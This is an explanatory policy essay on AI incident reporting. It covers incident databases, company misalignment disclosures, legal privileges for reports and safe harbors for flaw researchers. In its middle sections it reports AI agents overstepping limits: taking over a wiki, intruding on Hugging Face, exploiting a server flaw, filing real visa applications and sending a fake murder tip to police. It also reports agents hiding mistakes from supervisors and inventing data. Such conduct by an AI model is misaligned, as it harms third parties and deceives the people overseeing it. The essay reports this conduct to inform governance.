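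The forum has run an information exchange since March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but does not describe any. Sharing with governments is still only planned, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has shared its worst near miss.

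The forum is right that vague duties work badly, and they also help companies that want to evade them. Wei and Heim describe a case, taken from Pecht and colleagues (2005), in which carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to give the road safety regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

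But a definition can be precise without being narrow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the definition in the voluntary federal practices of October 2026. It covers an AI agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and so compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. "Significant" still leaves room for argument, but a developer would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before deciding whether to report. The deception category in the state laws does require that estimate.

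### Public records built from the news

While governments debated these duties, volunteers started keeping public records. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. People submit news stories, and editors review them and group those about the same event. According to Dixon and Frase, the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023. Frase sits on the board of the organisation that oversees it. By 2026 it had passed 1,300 incidents. Another repository, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, but it also includes controversies and classifies harm differently, so researchers can't easily combine the two.

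The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the work. Its AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for news stories, and software summarises and classifies them. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a typical entry, with an AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The monitor also records hazards, which need not involve any event. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is based on a company's warning about models it had not yet released. Automation makes the monitor broad, but a rising count may reflect more press coverage of AI as well as more failures. The count depends at least as much on how incidents are defined. Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents in the news since 2014, many times the number in the volunteers' database in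 2023.

Public records have had some influence. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, notes that The Guardian relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. McGregor, who founded the database, also says it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, a shared format for describing incidents. McGregor also credits the framework with prompting work at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO.

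News reports rarely give the cause of an incident. A journalist can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually can't see the test results, logs and internal warnings needed to find out why. News reports also miss failures that nobody outside the company noticed. Wei and Heim conclude that the independent databases often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat, and doubt that these databases can hold companies accountable beyond raising awareness.

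McGregor had hoped that companies would fill this gap by contributing their own incidents, but admits that after eight years they have not done so as the project intended. The reason given is that a frank written account of harm would be ideal evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because officials have long collected reports about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the various kinds of AI incident and is meant to open a path to federal reporting. McGregor, who founded the best-known public record of incidents, now calls for a "blameless" culture, at least partly because publicity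 alone did not persuade companies to contribute.

### What companies published in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began publishing more of their own incidents. OpenAI did so under pressure. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

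The standards followed on September 16. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against human intentions. It came with six reports from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that the agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. The state laws mostly leave out lesser events like these, so the framework does add to what the public knows. But OpenAI wrote the rules and applies them itself, and it adopted them only after outsiders had exposed an episode it had kept quiet about.

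Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it left out some details for the same reason. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic had notified. Hoefer reports that in one case, a model meant to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

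Another of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. During a test that involved visiting randomly chosen websites, a model found a page for tips about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. According to the police statement reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

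A strict reporting law would not have prevented most of that delay. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had done and another nine to notify the police. Even New York's 72-hour limit would have saved only about six days, if it covered such a minor event at all. A duty to monitor models during testing would have addressed the longer part of the delay. Anthropic in effect conceded this when it cut off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

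The case also shows why it helps to let the affected party speak. Anthropic had not named the organisations, but the police department identified itself and published the dates, so the public could judge how quickly the company had acted.

### Can the lessons be public if the reports are not?

Opponents of publishing incident reports first raise a security objection: a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server may show an attacker how to do it again. Wei and Heim accept this for security vulnerabilities but distinguish them from safety hazards, where sharing information is critical to learning. The two overlap when a model finds and exploits a flaw by itself, as in Anthropic's first category. Even then, the danger is greatest before someone repairs the flaw, which supports delaying the technical details rather than permanently withholding them.

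Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an investigator may need to know how a developer trained a model to explain its behaviour, and competitors would want the same information. Privacy matters most when a chatbot has harmed a user. A full report might reproduce conversations about the user's health or suicidal thoughts, and removing their name may not conceal their identity if the details are distinctive.

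The usual reply is that companies can give the authorities a complete account in confidence, and the authorities can publish a de-identified version that explains what went wrong and how to prevent it, much as NASA does with ASRS. Engineers elsewhere rarely need to know which company made the mistake. This approach addresses most of the privacy objection and much of the trade-secret objection, although the agency has to include enough technical detail for its summaries to be useful. The annual summaries planned under the state laws may be too late and too general to help.

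De-identification works less well for accountability, because customers choosing a supplier and people who suspect a model has harmed them need to know whose model failed. But the security and privacy objections mostly concern technical details and victims' identities, so they are seldom a reason to hide the developer's name. Anthropic's October report named the company responsible and described what its models had done, without identifying the affected organisations or including details that might help an attacker.

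## Should a report be shielded from enforcement and from use in court?

A company that cares only about money will report an incident when reporting costs less than silence. The expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by what the company would then have to pay. In an invented example, reporting an incident would bring $5 million in litigation, an unreported incident has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, and the penalty for concealing it is $1 million. The expected penalty for silence is then $100,000, one-fiftieth of the cost of reporting. A company caught hiding an incident would probably face the litigation as well, which raises the expected cost of silence to $600,000, still much less than the cost of reporting.

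The law can change this result by shielding the report, so that filing it no longer leads to the $5 million cost, or by making silence more expensive. If the chance of discovery stays at 10 per cent, the penalty for silence has to exceed $45 million before reporting is cheaper. If the penalty stays at $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, the chance of discovery has to exceed 83 per cent. Raising both is more realistic. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, any penalty above $5 million is enough.

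Heavier reporting duties can backfire. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and a company can't report problems it hasn't noticed. They also list risks of reporting that a shield against lawsuits would not remove. A report may expose trade secrets, damage the developer's reputation, or put it at a disadvantage if its competitors keep quiet.

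### Two shields in American law

Congress has used the first remedy in healthcare and in cybersecurity. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and other providers send reports of medical errors to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that analyses them and advises on prevention. The act is meant to encourage providers to report and analyse errors, according to *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

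Under the U.S. Code, material that a provider prepares for such a body and sends to it is privileged, as are the provider's deliberations within its reporting system. A plaintiff can't obtain this material in discovery, a journalist can't obtain it under freedom of information law, and a disciplinary board can't use it against a doctor. A criminal court can admit it only after a judge examines it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks material that identifies a provider, patient or reporter risks a penalty of up to $10,000. Employers may not punish staff who report in good faith.

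The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, billing information or anything else that exists separately from the reporting system. Sending a copy to a patient safety organization does not make the original privileged.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) combines a shield with a duty to report. Once its rules take effect, companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to tell the cybersecurity agency CISA about a serious cyber incident, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In return, the U.S. Code limits what others can do with the report:

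- Federal, state and local regulators may not use information they obtained solely from the report to take enforcement action against the company. This ban does not apply to a regulator that accepts reports to CISA in place of its own required reports.
- Nobody may use the report as evidence or obtain it in discovery. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it.
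- Nobody may sue the company merely for having submitted a required report.

A company that stays silent can lose the protection against regulators. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can ask the company for information and then issue a subpoena. CISA may pass what it learns from the subpoena to the attorney general or a regulator, who can use it for enforcement or prosecution. CIRCIA therefore lowers the legal risk of reporting and raises the legal risk of staying silent.

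Nobody yet knows how well this works. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 statutory deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The draft text is not public, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

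CIRCIA's shield is also easier to justify than one for AI developers, because a company that reports a break-in is usually its victim. Hugging Face was the victim in the July 2026 intrusion, which OpenAI's agents carried out. The hospital privilege is the closer precedent for AI developers, because hospitals report harm that they may have caused.

### One report under three rules

Suppose an AI agent managing prescriptions for a pharmacy chain doubles a patient's dose, and the patient is hospitalized. The developer's engineers discover that a colleague had switched off a safety check two weeks earlier to make the system faster, and they include this in their report to the regulator.

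If the report is not shielded, a journalist can request it and the regulator can use it to justify a fine. The patient's lawyer can demand a copy and read the sentence about the safety check to a jury.

Confidentiality alone, which is roughly what the three state laws offer, keeps journalists from getting the report. A regulator can still act on it, and a lawyer can still demand the developer's own copy. Confidentiality therefore gives the developer little formal protection from lawsuits, though it may help in practice, because a patient who never learns that an AI agent was involved won't know whom to sue.

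Under a full privilege modelled on CIRCIA, the regulator can't base a fine on the report and the patient's lawyer can't obtain it. But the lawyer can still demand the prescription records, the agent's logs and the entry showing who switched off the check and when, and can question the engineers under oath. The patient may well win, but can't use the explanation the engineers gave in the report. Similarly, people suing over a plane crash can use the investigators' factual reports but not the accident board's conclusions.

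That loss could be serious with AI. An agent's logs may be enormous, and finding out why it acted as it did may require running the same model again, which perhaps only the developer can do. A patient with a good lawyer and an expensive expert could manage without the report, but someone with a small claim probably couldn't.

European law gives claimants more help. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes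 that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The directive creates no special privilege for incident reports, so an injured person could still ask for a report even if the EU's AI Office had promised leniency. But only individuals can claim under the directive. A company whose servers an AI agent had attacked would have to rely on other law.

### What hospitals did with their privilege

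American hospitals have had their privilege for two decades, and they still fail to record much of the harm they cause. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors from the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) identified harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the systems had missed 49 per cent of the 266 events, and that the inspectors couldn't tell whether the systems had captured another 16 per cent.

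These figures don't show that the privilege failed. In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 18 per cent the hospital did not normally record such events. A promise of secrecy won't make staff report events they don't regard as reportable. The hospitals also missed a smaller share of harm events than the 86 per cent that HHS OIG had found in 2012. The privilege may have contributed to that improvement, but there was no comparison group of hospitals without it.

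A legal duty to report did not work well either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. The duty seems to have worked better than relying on voluntary reports, though the numbers are very small and hospitals still left two-thirds of the events it covered unreported.

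In a 2019 review, HHS OIG found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80 per cent of those thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. That figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion and leaves out those that saw no point in joining. In 2025, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that the programme "has fallen short" of producing learning on a national scale, partly because providers define harm in different ways. Both reviews found that hospitals were unsure how far the legal protection extended. A hospital lawyer who can't predict whether a court will honour the privilege has good reason to advise against writing a candid analysis.

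### When lawyers run the investigation

Companies that suffer data breaches offer better evidence of how fear of litigation affects what people write down. No dedicated privilege covers their investigations, so they rely on the protections for legal work. US law protects communications between lawyers and clients, including communications with consultants the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. It also protects documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely. A company that wants to keep its investigation out of court therefore has its lawyers hire the investigators and control what they produce.

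For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others about this practice. None of the 23 lawyers in the group always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

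The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client's staff, and preferred firms that didn't already know the client's network. Many refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing because they feared that sharing a document would forfeit its legal protection. Two court decisions, in 2020 and 2021, had made them doubt that they could keep any written report secret. Courts have since made this protection even harder to claim, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

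Interviews can't show how common these habits are, and some interviewees suspected that breach lawyers exaggerate the importance of privilege because it keeps them in charge. But the lawyers' accounts are more believable because the practices they described made them look bad. AI companies face the same temptation. McGregor's advice that they have lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements may be prudent, but in data breaches, involving lawyers has often left engineers with less information.

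The study supports the shield that Schwarcz and colleagues propose. It would protect material produced in an investigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved, but require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write frankly about what went wrong, and outsiders would still get the evidence they need to hold the company responsible. In the pharmacy case, the developer would have to hand over the record of the disabled check but could keep its discussion of why nobody objected confidential.

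### What the AI proposals would protect

Dixon and Frase's hybrid scheme for CSET left out legal protection, but other proposals include it. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want regulation to protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation" in a reporting system, and they cite safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation as models. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which they suggest independent auditors could help detect. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive those of other developers, which would be de-identified. Suitable government bodies would know who had sent each report.

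The phrase "arising from participation" is ambiguous. It might only protect a developer from being sued for filing a report and from having the report used against it. But it could also excuse the developer from paying for the harm that the report describes. Neither the patient safety privilege nor CIRCIA provides that broader protection.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because the hospital evidence shows little about the effect of a privilege. The brief also calls for mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an AI agent to the company responsible. These measures would make incidents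 more likely to be discovered, so GovAI is in effect proposing both remedies together. Preserving data matters especially if reports become privileged, because an injured person would then depend on the logs.

SAFE, the industry's planned exchange modelled on ASRS, would rely on confidentiality instead. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would look for recurring failures without assigning blame. The draft plan also calls for affected organisations to be notified promptly and for no single company to control the exchange's governance. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it to public comment on August 4.

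SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, and a private exchange has no power to grant immunity or block a subpoena. Taking part might even weaken a company's legal position, since sharing a lawyer's document with an outsider can forfeit its legal privilege. SAFE might therefore work best for near misses, where nobody has been injured and a lawsuit is unlikely. In August it was still a proposal.

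### Would a shield protect the wrong companies?

Critics of safe harbors argue that a company will take less care if it can confess without consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, assessed a proposed framework for governing frontier AI and identified liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other duties. The critics' argument is strong against excusing companies from paying for harm but weaker against shielding a report, because the developer in the pharmacy case would still have to compensate the patient if the patient could prove the claim from other evidence. A regulator can also attach conditions to the protection, as the FAA does when it denies its penalty waiver to pilots involved in accidents or deliberate violations.

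A privilege deprives injured people of evidence, but how much they lose depends on what the company would have written without it. If fear of a lawsuit would have stopped the engineers from writing anything, an injured person is no worse off, because there would have been no report to use. If the law would have forced the company to write a full account anyway, the privilege takes away useful evidence without benefiting the public. The case for a shield is therefore stronger for voluntary reports and near misses than for mandatory reports of serious injuries. But even a mandatory report can be too brief to be useful, and a company might say more than the form requires if a limited privilege covered its analysis of causes.

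A company might also report mainly to protect itself. It could put its most damaging documents into a report to try to keep them out of court, or file quickly when it suspects that a regulator is about to find out. The US laws address the first tactic by leaving existing records open to discovery. The second is harder to prevent, though an early report has some value whatever the motive. CIRCIA restricts only information that a regulator obtained "solely" through a report, so a regulator that learns the same facts independently can still act. But a company could spend years disputing where each fact came from. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI after it voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Under a shield like CIRCIA's, the state would have had to show what it knew from other sources.

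### Protecting the people who find flaws

Outside researchers want a safe harbor that protects them from developers, whereas the proposals above protect developers from regulators and plaintiffs. These researchers look for ways to make AI systems misbehave, which can mean breaking a developer's terms of use, and the developer could respond by closing their accounts or suing them. The safe harbor would cover researchers who act in good faith. It would take no evidence away from injured people and should increase the chance that someone discovers a hidden problem.

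Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe years of work on reporting AI flaws, beginning with the argument that good-faith research deserves legal protection. They also surveyed 12 reporting systems and found practical obstacles. Even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. A trick that works on one company's model will often work on another's, so a conscientious researcher might have to fill in a dozen different forms, which could take a day or more. Many people post the flaw on social media instead.

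FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system released on July 1, 2026. A user answers six required questions and, depending on the problem, up to 24 more. The system then suggests which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the report. It accepts reports of both flaws and incidents, so the user doesn't need to know which term applies. If a case involves child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess, the system directs the user to the authorities and does not accept the material.

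Zhu and colleagues consulted Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, among others, but at its release FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Users can download their report and send it to other organisations. A submission system can't stop a developer from suing the sender, so researchers would still need either a promise from the developer not to sue or a change in the law.
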